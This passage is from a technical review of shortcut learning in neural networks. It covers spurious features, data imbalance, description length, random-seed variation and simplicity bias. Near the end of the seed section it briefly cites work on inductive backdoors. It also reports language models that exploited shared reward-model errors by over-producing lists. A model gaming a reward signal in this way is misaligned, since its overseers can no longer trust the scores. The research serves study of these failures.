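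The other reason is that a strongly correlated feature is harder to unlearn. Suppose that part of the network already makes the best possible use of the spurious feature and the rest still outputs almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues show that the push towards the core feature in the rest of the network is then

4m(1 − m)

times as strong as it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.84 at m = 0.3, 0.64 at m = 0.2, 0.36 at m = 0.1 and 0.04 at m = 0.01. It changes smoothly, but its inverse is nearly flat for large m and steep for small m, so the observed threshold need not be a sharp boundary. The estimated time for XOR to overtake a spurious feature, which LaBonte and Muthukumar derived, also lengthens as m falls below roughly 0.2.

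*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar threshold in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents picked up a misleading cue when it matched the choice of tool in at least 80% of the training examples that contained it, and mostly did not at 70% or below. However, the experiment measured whether the agents used the cue after training, not how long the cue delayed them in learning the true rule.

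### What happens to the spurious feature afterwards

Qiu and colleagues also tracked the weights of individual hidden units. Some units developed large weights on the spurious inputs early in training and kept them. The units that later learned the core feature had not gone through this early growth. A four-layer network showed the same division, and the core units in each layer took their input mainly from core units in the layer below.

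They looked for a similar division in image networks by retraining the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counting the units with large weights each time. The two sets shared about as many units as random sets would, so these counts do not show that image networks keep the two features apart. On Waterbirds, they found 135 units for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in common. Sets of the same sizes chosen at random from the network's 1,622 active units would also share 6 on average. On CelebA the overlap was 12, where chance would give about 14. The evidence from the simpler networks is more direct.

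When the correlation was strong, the spurious feature stayed in the network after it had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on the weights. At m = 0.4 it faded. The loss helps to explain why it can persist. Let C be the core feature's contribution to the margin and S the spurious feature's contribution on majority examples. For a given C, the logistic loss is lowest when

(1 − m)/(1 + e^(C+S)) = m/(1 + e^(C−S)).

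At m = 0.1, the best value of S is 2.20 when C is 0 and 1.16 when C is 3. As C grows without limit, this equation gives S a limit of ½ log((1 − m)/m), or 1.10, although Qiu and colleagues write that S goes to zero. The spurious weight in the linear model approached the same value of 1.10. The spurious feature's share of the output shrinks because C grows while S stays above zero.

A network can learn the spurious and core features in overlapping phases. In the staircase task, the network learned parts of both at the same time. This is a problem for remedies that identify minority examples by the mistakes a network makes early in training.

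Pretraining also affects whether a network moves from the easy feature to the true rule. Qiu and colleagues joined pictures of trucks and cars to easier images, such as handwritten digits or clothing, that matched the label 95% of the time. The added images affected pretrained networks less than networks that started from random weights. On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights did not learn to recognise the birds. A small set of minority examples can push a network away from using the background, but it may not be enough to teach a network without pretraining the shape of a bird.

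### Transformers that do better with unbalanced data

Qiu and colleagues' networks learned the core feature most easily when the spurious feature was uninformative. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found the opposite in some small transformers. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was even or odd. The shortcut was whether the largest number was even or odd.

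They trained on a fixed set of 16,384 lists for 15,000 epochs, where an epoch now meant one pass through the set, and ran each setting with 30 random seeds. The test set contained 2,048 examples, all minority ones. A run counted as successful if the network classified all of them correctly at any regular check. The transformers had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads per layer.

| Transformer | m = 0.5 | m = 0.3 | m = 0.1 |
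|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

With 30 runs per setting, the rise from 0 to 23 successes in the largest model and the fall from 10 to 0 in the smallest are too big to be chance. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 runs of the largest model succeeded at m = 0.1, but 15 of those 21 later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

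Chou and Hoang repeated the experiment with a shortcut based on the first number instead of the largest. The largest model succeeded in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs as m fell from 0.5 to 0.1. The smallest model succeeded in 3%, 23% and 7%, so it did not repeat the steady decline it had shown in the earlier experiment.

They also changed the label to the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. A shortcut with three possible values matches this label a third of the time by chance. When the shortcut was the first number's remainder and matched at that rate, the largest model never succeeded. It succeeded in 90% of runs when the shortcut matched half the time, and in 93% when it matched only 15% of the time. A shortcut that matches less often than chance is still informative, because it makes the other two labels more likely. So success seems to depend on whether the shortcut is informative, not on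 whether it is usually right.

### Does the minority's gradient cause the change?

Chou and Hoang explain their result by what they call shortcut saturation. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the minority examples have much larger gradients than the majority examples, as in gradient starvation. They say a two-layer model can learn the true rule from these larger gradients, while in a one-layer model the two rules compete for the same weights.

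Some of the measurements fit this account. At m = 0.1, the largest models first developed attention heads that picked out large numbers, as the shortcut requires. By the end of training, the successful runs put 22% of their attention on the largest number, while the unsuccessful runs put 62% there. The average gradient was about 17 times as large on minority examples as on majority examples in the largest model, and about 9 times as large in the smallest.

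But a ratio of 9 is also what one would measure in a network that had stopped moving. Training comes to rest when the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. If g_maj and g_min are the average gradients on majority and minority examples, this means that

(1 − m)·g_maj + m·g_min = 0.

The two gradients then point in opposite directions, and the minority gradient is (1 − m)/m times as large as the other, a ratio of 2.33 at m = 0.3 and 9 at m = 0.1. In the smallest model, Chou and Hoang measured ratios of 2.37 and 8.84, with the gradients pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. The larger ratio in the two-layer model is not conclusive either, because Chou and Hoang measured it at the end of training, when most runs had already learned the true rule. Learning the rule may have produced that ratio.

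Chou and Hoang did not directly change the balance of gradients to test whether the success rate would change, and they describe their evidence as correlational. They did switch off attention heads in trained models. In the smallest model, trained with the first number as the shortcut, this raised accuracy on minority examples by 42 percentage points. This shows that attention was carrying out the shortcut in that model, but not what makes other models stop using the shortcut.

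At m = 0.5, by contrast, the largest model's 0% success rate reflects a failure to learn the parity of the sum, not reliance on the shortcut. The shortcut is right exactly half the time there, so it carries no information about the label, and the model did not develop heads that strongly favoured large numbers. The transformers that Paren trained on a single parity also struggled, although their data had no competing feature. With large training sets, even their accuracy on the training examples stayed low, which suggests that they were learning too slowly.

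### Why an informative shortcut might help

One possibility is that the shortcut and the true rule share a component. To compute either the parity of the largest number (the shortcut) or the parity of the sum (the true rule), a network has to represent which numbers are even. In balanced data, no single number helps predict the label, so nothing simple leads the network to that representation.

Chou and Hoang's measurements are consistent with this. They scored how well the heads' outputs separated even from odd numbers, on a scale with a maximum of 0.87. When the preference for large numbers was strongest, the largest model scored 0.80 at m = 0.1 but only 0.29 at m = 0.5. The smallest model scored 0.74 at m = 0.1 but never learned the true rule, so a model that separates even from odd also needs a way to combine all five numbers. A direct test would supply the even-odd distinction from the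 start and check whether models trained at m = 0.5 then learn the true rule.

Theory also suggests that imbalance can make parities easier to learn. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) explains that biased inputs effectively turn a parity into a staircase, which gradient descent can learn in stages. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can nearly compute a parity after one large training step if an imbalance in the data reveals which inputs matter. Neither result covers Chou and Hoang's lists, where the imbalance is in the relation between one number and the sum of the others.

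In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that biased inputs had a modest effect and that repeating a small training set sped up learning more. To learn the parity of 6 bits out of 20, a two-layer network needed about 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples but more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. The advantage remained after they removed the bias in the inputs. They attribute the advantage to chance patterns in small samples, which make the output weights grow faster and so increase the gradient on the first layer.

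An informative shortcut could speed up learning in the same way, by making the later layers grow early. Repetition alone does not explain Chou and Hoang's results, because their training sets were the same size at every minority share.

### The cost of describing a rule

Marty and colleagues use their compression account to predict how much data a network needs before it changes features. The network should prefer the rule that gives the shortest description of the rule and the training labels together. For N examples, the cost to minimise is

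total cost = L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictions.

As an invented example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.2 excess bits per label, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves none. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut requires 100 + 200 = 300 bits in total and the true rule requires 1,000, so the shortcut gives the shorter description. With 10,000 examples, the shortcut requires 2,100 bits and the true rule still requires 1,000. The totals are equal at N = 4,500 examples, where 100 + 0.2N = 1,000.

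If the core feature is always right and the shortcut is wrong in a share m of cases, the shortcut's excess cost per label is

−m·log₂(m) − (1 − m)·log₂(1 − m).

An excess of 0.2 bits corresponds to a minority share, m, of about 3%. At m = 0.01 the excess is 0.08 bits, and the crossing point in the worked example moves to about 11,100 training examples. In an exact tie the excess is zero, so no amount of data from the same source would make the true rule take fewer bits than the easy feature.

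Marty and colleagues estimated L for a real feature by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative. They increased the training set in steps and added up the excess loss on new examples until the network converged. A feature that a network learns from few examples has a short description under this estimate. Estimating L this way makes the theory testable but weakens it as an explanation, because the theory then predicts what networks do with two features from how quickly similar networks learn each one alone.

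The experiments tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was at least 5. The digit always determined the label, and the colour matched the label in 75% of the pictures (m = 0.25). Small networks with two hidden layers relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was large. The change occurred at about the size where the theory's estimates for the two features crossed, but it was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. When colour was less reliable, the change occurred at a smaller training set size. Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

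### When more data makes a network less robust

The same formula implies that more data can lead a network away from the core feature. Marty and colleagues flipped the label in 15% of the pictures, so a network using only the digit could be right at most 85% of the time. Each picture also had one of 100 patterns in its last column of pixels. With half of the patterns, red meant the label for larger digits, and with the other half, green did. Colour alone didn't help predict the label, but colour and pattern together gave every label exactly, including the flipped ones.

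The pattern rule takes many bits to describe because using it requires memorising each pattern's group. But the digit rule needs an extra 0.61 bits per label. If the pattern rule took 5,000 more bits to describe than the digit rule (another invented number), it would give the shorter total description after about 8,200 examples. As predicted, the trained networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and on the patterns with more data. Increasing the number of patterns delayed the change.

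A network that uses the patterns can fail on pictures with new patterns. This is a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because the best predictor for the training source has to use the patterns. A larger sample from the same source makes the failure worse, although it helps in the case without flipped labels.

### Where the results conflict

Across these experiments, networks tend to learn an informative easy feature first, and minority examples can later bring them to the true rule if there is enough time or data. The experiments differ on the effect of imbalance. The table lists Qiu and colleagues' factor of 4m(1 − m) and the crossing point in the invented 100-bit and 1,000-bit example beside the success rate of Chou and Hoang's largest model.

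| Minority share m | Relative push towards the core feature (Qiu and colleagues) | Examples needed in the invented case (Marty and colleagues' formula) | Successful runs (Chou and Hoang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 900 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 1,021 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1,919 | 77% |

By the first two measures, balanced data should make the true rule easiest to learn, but Chou and Hoang's largest model did worst on it. Description length cannot explain this. At m = 0.1, the shortcut leaves an excess of 0.47 bits per label, or about 7,700 bits for 16,384 lists. If the successful networks found the shortest description, the true rule must take fewer bits than this excess plus the few bits that describe the shortcut. At m = 0.5, recording the labels without any rule takes 16,384 bits, so the true rule should have been the shortest description by a wider margin. The formula compares the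 lengths of descriptions and assumes that training can find the shortest one, which apparently did not happen here.

An easier version of the task helps reconcile the results. When Chou and Hoang drew the numbers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, all ten runs of the largest model succeeded at every minority share. With stronger weight decay, all ten runs succeeded at m = 0.5 and eight of ten succeeded at each of the other two shares, a difference that could be chance. Imbalance seems to help when a network cannot find the true rule from balanced data in the available time. When it can, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, an informative shortcut mostly delays learning the rule.

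The type of network may also matter. Qiu and colleagues trained feed-forward networks on new examples using SGD with momentum, while Chou and Hoang trained transformers on a fixed set using a variant of Adam. In Paren's experiments, more data helped feed-forward networks but could slow transformers down. No experiment has yet varied the architecture, optimiser and data supply one at a time when a shortcut is present.

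The evidence on capacity is also mixed. Qiu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a unit dominated by the spurious feature receives no gradient on the core inputs, so a small network could run out of units free to learn the core feature. This is consistent with the one-layer transformers that stayed on the shortcut. But Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks could do worse on minority examples. Their analysis assumes a noisy core feature, so it may not apply to the parity of a sum, which has no exceptions.

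Deeper models did not always do better in Chou and Hoang's own experiments either. When the label was the remainder of the sum divided by 3 and the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, a model with one layer and one head succeeded in 50% of runs at its best setting. No two-layer model succeeded in more than 27% of runs, and Chou and Hoang have no explanation for why the shallower model did better.

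## Training the same model many times with different random seeds

Chou and Hoang trained the same transformer repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and some copies learned the true rule while others did not. The same method can test whether the loss determines which feature a network uses. If models that differ only in their seed score equally well on held-out examples but behave differently on examples where the features conflict, the loss did not determine that behaviour.

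Agreement between runs is harder to interpret than variation, particularly with few runs. If one run in ten behaves differently from the rest, a set of three has a 73% chance of containing no such run, and a set of 20 still has a 12% chance.

### Fifty image classifiers

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of them. The ordinary test score therefore gave almost no indication of which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated versions.

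Some of the spread in any such experiment comes from the test set, because equally good models get different examples wrong. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) measured this effect using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between runs. ImageNet has 50,000 test pictures, enough to keep the effect to about 0.2 points, so this effect cannot explain the 2.4 points on pixelated pictures.

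D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical task. Networks trained with different random seeds performed alike on ordinary retinal photographs, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. BERT models trained with different seeds also differed in how strongly they associated gender with occupation.

### One hundred copies of BERT

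In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and the random seed affected only the starting weights of a new output layer and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from the same source as the training data.

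In the training data, when the first sentence of a pair contains all the words of the second, the second often follows from the first, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on sentence pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. The examples below have the same forms as theirs, and in each, the second sentence does not follow from the first.

| Form | Example | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
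|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The baker thanked the pilot. / The pilot thanked the baker. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The baker near the pilot thanked the guards. / The guards thanked the pilot. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The bakers thanked the pilot who the guard saw. / The pilot thanked the guard. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The bakers thanked the pilot and the guard. / The pilot thanked the guard. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
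| Passive | The baker was thanked by the pilot. / The baker thanked the pilot. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The copies varied widely on the first four forms, but all failed on the passive, possibly because only the passive example keeps the shared words in the same order. A copy that had learned to detect a change in word order could reject the other four and still accept the passive.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are equally easy for training to reach, so small differences in the starting weights or the order of the data decide between them. Later work on the same 100 copies partly supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that copies relying on word overlap and copies using sentence structure lay in separate low-loss regions. That explains how the two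 groups could stay apart, but does not show that both regions were equally easy to reach.

### Seed studies of newer language models

Researchers have since repeated the more compute-intensive first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 such runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* describes training in these runs as broadly stable, with a few identifiable outliers.

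Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds assigned to the next token (a word or part of a word). During training, the predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Predictions were also more alike for frequent tokens than for rare ones. These comparisons do not show whether two models use the same feature, because different features can lead to the same prediction on ordinary text.

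*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested grammar more directly, using three seeds for each of 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02. The gap exceeded 0.16 in a tenth of the cases, and seeds tended to disagree most on phenomena that the models had learned less well. Three seeds are enough to show that most results were stable, but they could easily miss a rare alternative solution.

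When ordinary test scores also vary between seeds, differences on other tests may only reflect how well each run learned the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on one standard language task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs on a 1,000-question benchmark was about twice the sampling error.

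An average over seeds can also hide two distinct outcomes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition and tested on longer numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed one cluster with high accuracy and another with low accuracy, so the average described neither group well. In *weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, some fine-tuning runs went from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen members of a pattern while others failed. The training loss of the successful runs showed no corresponding jump.

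### Two algebraic rules that fit the same data

Another experiment used two algebraic rules that fit the training data exactly equally well. A finite group is a finite set with a rule, subject to certain conditions, for combining any two elements into a third. One example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Another 120-element group pairs each of the 60 rearrangements that need an even number of swaps with a switch that is either on or off. With suitable labels, the multiplication tables of these two groups agree in 7,920 of their 14,400 cells, or 55%.

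The researchers trained small networks only on the cells where the tables agreed, then used the other cells to see which rule each network had learned. They used the entire training set at every step, so the starting weights were the only source of randomness. They later repeated the experiment with two 24-element groups: the rearrangements of four objects and the corresponding group with a switch.

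| Size of each group | Runs | Learned the rearrangement group | Learned the group with a switch | Learned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | about 4% | about 6% | about 90% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

In the first case, the difference in how many networks learned each rule could be due to chance. In the second, about 93% of the networks that learned either rule learned the same one, so training clearly favored that rule, although some seeds still led to the other.

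Some of the networks that learned neither rule may have found a third rule that the researchers did not recognise, rather than just memorising the training cells. When trained on 60% of the cells shared by the larger groups, networks always filled in the remaining shared cells correctly, even if they followed neither rule elsewhere.

For the smaller groups, networks that learned the more common rule tended to finish with a lower training loss, smaller weights and a lower local learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity from the shape of the loss around it. The losses differed even though the two rules fit the training cells equally well, because the classification loss keeps falling as the margins grow. These results are consistent with a preference for simple solutions, but many networks that learned neither rule also had a low loss and a low coefficient. The loss and the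 coefficient were also so closely correlated that the experiment could not separate their effects.

The researchers also made small random changes to the weights at different points in training to find out when the outcome became fixed. It was not fixed at the start, but it was fixed well before it could be predicted from the network's answers on the other cells. Once a network had learned either rule, its answers stopped changing, while networks that learned neither often kept changing their answers on cells outside the training set.

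### Whether the choice is arbitrary or systematic

Underspecification suggests that the solution a run reaches should depend on arbitrary details such as the seed, whereas simplicity bias suggests that every run should settle on the easier feature. Both can hold if the seed gives each feature a random head start and the model also learns the easier feature faster. The head start can then decide the outcome when the features are close in difficulty, but no likely head start can make up for a large difference.

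For example, suppose the spurious product in the two-layer linear model starts at 0.001, and the seed sets the core product between a third of that value and three times it, with values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the starting ratio at which the two features end up with equal shares of the output, and the resulting percentage of runs that rely mainly on the core feature.

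| Scales (spurious and core) | Core starting value needed, relative to the spurious one | Runs that rely mainly on the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 91 times | 0% |
| 1.5 and 1 | 10 times | 0% |
| 1.1 and 1 | 1.9 times | 20% |
| 1 and 1 | equal | 50% |

The percentages depend on the assumed range of starting values. A wide network averages over many hidden units, which could make the head starts smaller and the runs more alike.

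Experiments in which one feature is much easier to learn than the others fit this account. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) extended Shah and colleagues' joined pictures to four parts, each of which predicted the label: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. When only one part was informative, networks learned the digit most easily. When all four were informative, Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks in each experiment and repeated each experiment five times. Every network relied only on the digit and scored no better than chance when the digit was uninformative.

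At the other extreme, two features can be almost equally easy to learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze with a black background. In an RGB image, yellow has high red and green values, so an agent could find the line using either. When the agents then had to choose between a red line and a green line, their preferences split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The seed changed the training mazes as well as the starting weights.

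In a further experiment with 512 agents, one agent navigated well but had a strong preference that none of the others shared. A rare outcome like this would probably not appear in a study with only a few seeds.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, come closest to varying how much easier one solution is to learn than another. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted both the rule of moving the first auxiliary verb and the rule of moving the main verb's auxiliary. Both rules give the right question for "The gull can fly". For "The gull that can swim will fly", only the second does, because it moves "will" instead of "can".

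The models also had to copy other statements unchanged. These statements gave no direct evidence about how to form questions, but some had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "that can swim" above. Qin and colleagues argue that such clauses make it more efficient to represent the sentence's structure, which the main-auxiliary rule also requires. Changing the statements could therefore make that rule easier to learn, even though both rules would still fit the training questions equally well.

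With no interrupted statements, none of the 50 seeds led to the main-auxiliary rule. When every copied statement contained an interruption, most runs strongly favoured that rule. As predicted, the seeds agreed at these extremes and varied between them. With certain mixtures, such as one in which 10% of the statements had no interruption, the runs that settled down clustered near 0% or 100% accuracy on questions where the rules conflict. All runs answered the ordinary test questions perfectly.

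However, mixed data also produced more runs that never settled on a rule. Their accuracy on the conflicting questions kept rising and falling during training, so some of the differences between seeds may depend on when training stopped. Results also depended on how many different sentence structures the copied statements contained. With fewer than 5, models handled familiar structures correctly but did not learn a general rule, and with 5 to 20, training was often unstable.

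### Results that a single scale of ease does not explain

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to recognise valid strings of brackets. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, while every invalid string failed both conditions. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested.

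No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, but models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the seed. Weight decay made one-layer and three-layer models more likely to count brackets, but made two-layer models more likely to check nesting. If weight decay favours simpler rules, which rule is simpler must depend on the depth of the network, not only on the rules themselves. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* likewise found that transformers varied on a similar task, while LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input in order, consistently learned the nesting rule.

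Some of the one-layer models trained without weight decay instead judged the conflicting strings by the first bracket alone. This rule would have failed on half of the invalid training strings, so the models could not have relied on it during the ordinary test. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of strings. Models trained with different seeds can therefore differ in which remnants of abandoned rules they keep, as well as in which of two rules that fit the data they learned.

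The algebraic experiment only partly supports the idea that ease of learning affects which solution a network settles on. For one pair of groups, networks learned only the group in which the order of combination does not matter, which seems the simpler of the two. But the researchers found no measure of a group's complexity that consistently predicted which group the networks would learn. The BERT experiment did not separately measure how easy word order and sentence structure were to learn, so the variation between its runs does not show that the two were about equally easy.

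Some models vary with the seed and still share the same errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting how much people would like them. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. At the largest size, accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed disagreed less, so fine-tuning the same pretrained model repeatedly can understate how much the outcome depends on chance.

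Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models to earn high scores from these reward models. In the preference data for one task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, lists made up about 50% of the language model's answers for three of the five reward models, and also when it was trained on the average score of all five. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between seeds, but not errors that most of the models share.

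## Whether gradient descent or the architecture makes the choice

When networks trained with different random seeds all prefer the same easy feature, the preference could come from the training method or from the architecture, the arrangement of layers and units that turns a list of weights into a function. According to the path explanation, gradient descent learns the easy feature fastest, and little error remains by the time the complex feature starts to develop. According to the volume explanation, the preference comes from the architecture, because most weight settings that fit the training data compute simple functions and almost any search would end at one of them.

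### Counting the weight settings

Suppose that 1,000 weight settings implement the background rule, 10 implement the shape rule, and all 1,010 fit the training pictures. A blind search, which draws settings at random until one fits, then finds the background rule about 99% of the time. Real weights vary continuously, so the comparison is between the volumes of weight space that the rules occupy, not the number of settings. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Scimeca and colleagues with applying this idea to shortcuts by arguing that networks learn simple features because those features occupy most of the weight space.

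The two explanations agree in the one-layer linear model with feature scales of 3 and 1. If we draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only the pairs for which 3w₁ + w₂ is almost exactly 1, the average of these pairs is (0.3, 0.1), which is also where gradient descent from zero ends. The spurious feature supplies more of the output than the core feature in about 66% of the pairs. A larger scale therefore makes a feature faster to learn and also makes more of the solutions rely mainly on it. But the individual pairs vary widely, whereas gradient descent from zero always ends at the average.

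### Which functions random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew up to 10 billion random weight settings for a small network and recorded which function each one computed. The network had seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, which gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all were equally likely, almost certainly no function would come up twice.

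Some functions came up repeatedly. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed 1/(88.7r), which puts the most common one at about 1.1% of draws. If this curve extends to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although 10 billion draws can confirm only about the first ten. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten the list of each one's 128 answers.

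A general result about mappings from inputs to outputs led Valle Pérez and colleagues to expect this. It limits the probability of a function with complexity K to at most

2^(−aK + b),

where a and b depend on the architecture. The formula does not prove that some functions are much more common than others, but it implies that if some are, the common ones must be simple. To apply the result to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues also had to assume that SGD samples the solutions with zero training error almost uniformly. The later disputes are mostly about this assumption.

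Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a related result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. If a small network can compute the right function, a large network can contain it in a great many ways, because the spare weights can vary without disturbing the output much. A large network drawn uniformly from those that fit n examples therefore has an error on new examples of at most about

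wdWD/n,

where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. For a large network with 10 layers of 1,000 units and a small one with 3 layers of 10 units, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights.

The theorem covers new examples from the same source as the training data. If background and bird always match in that source, the smallest network that fits may compute the background rule, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a mallard in a forest. Madhow and Wang also allow for some wrong labels, so one could treat the background rule as the truth and the minority labels as errors. But the bound then grows roughly in proportion to the width times the share of errors. At a minority share of 5%, it is uninformative for networks more than about 20 units wide.

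### How the activation function and weight scale change the result

Not all networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. For one measure, they broke each function into a sum of waves and calculated how much of it consisted of high frequencies, which make the output change quickly as the input changes.

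The complexity of the functions depended strongly on the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. Random ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions at any depth and weight scale. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or the weights larger. With sine, for example, this happens because doubling the weight inside the wave doubles its frequency, whereas doubling a ReLU unit's weights only doubles its output. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, removed the effect of weight scale, and skip connections kept complexity low.

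Teney and colleagues then tested whether this affects shortcut learning. They placed a coloured band beside each handwritten digit and trained two-layer networks to predict a number that rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour. They multiplied the input to every activation function by a constant, which they varied between networks. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, networks with a small constant relied on the colour. Accuracy based on the digit peaked at an intermediate constant, then fell as the random functions became too complex.

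This experiment shows that the architecture can change which feature a trained network uses, but it does not separate the effect of a function's volume in parameter space from the effect of the path gradient descent takes. The constant also multiplies the gradients of the weights inside the activation function, so it changes how fast features develop as well as which functions are common.

### Fitting data by guessing

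A more direct test is to replace gradient descent with blind search. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a method they call Guess and Check, which draws each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and keeps the first network that classifies every training example correctly. They tested it on LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, using between 2 and 32 training examples from two classes of handwritten digits or small photographs. The same network could fit the training examples and misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the data did not force it to generalise.

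Guess and Check still did much better than a linear model. When the researchers rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size and compared networks with similar training losses, it was about as accurate as SGD. SGD did much better when they didn't match the losses, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced part of the similarity to the starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of zeros and sevens.

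| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Weights as large as 1 produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the answers are correct, and SGD almost stops. The standard starting weights are smaller in wider layers, which lets training continue and increase the margins. The scale does not affect Guess and Check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this ReLU network by the same positive number does not change the network's answers.

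Chance accuracy is about 50%, so the architecture and the 16 examples added about 33 percentage points under blind search, and SGD added another 13.5. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved their accuracy on new images in almost all cases. The most accurate functions must therefore occupy a small part of the region that fits the data, and gradient descent moves towards them.

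### Why blind search stays small

A random function has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching n two-class labels. That is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples, 1 in 4.3 billion for 32, and about 1 in 10³⁰ for 100. A network that tends towards the right kind of function needs fewer random draws to find a match, but the number still grows exponentially with n.

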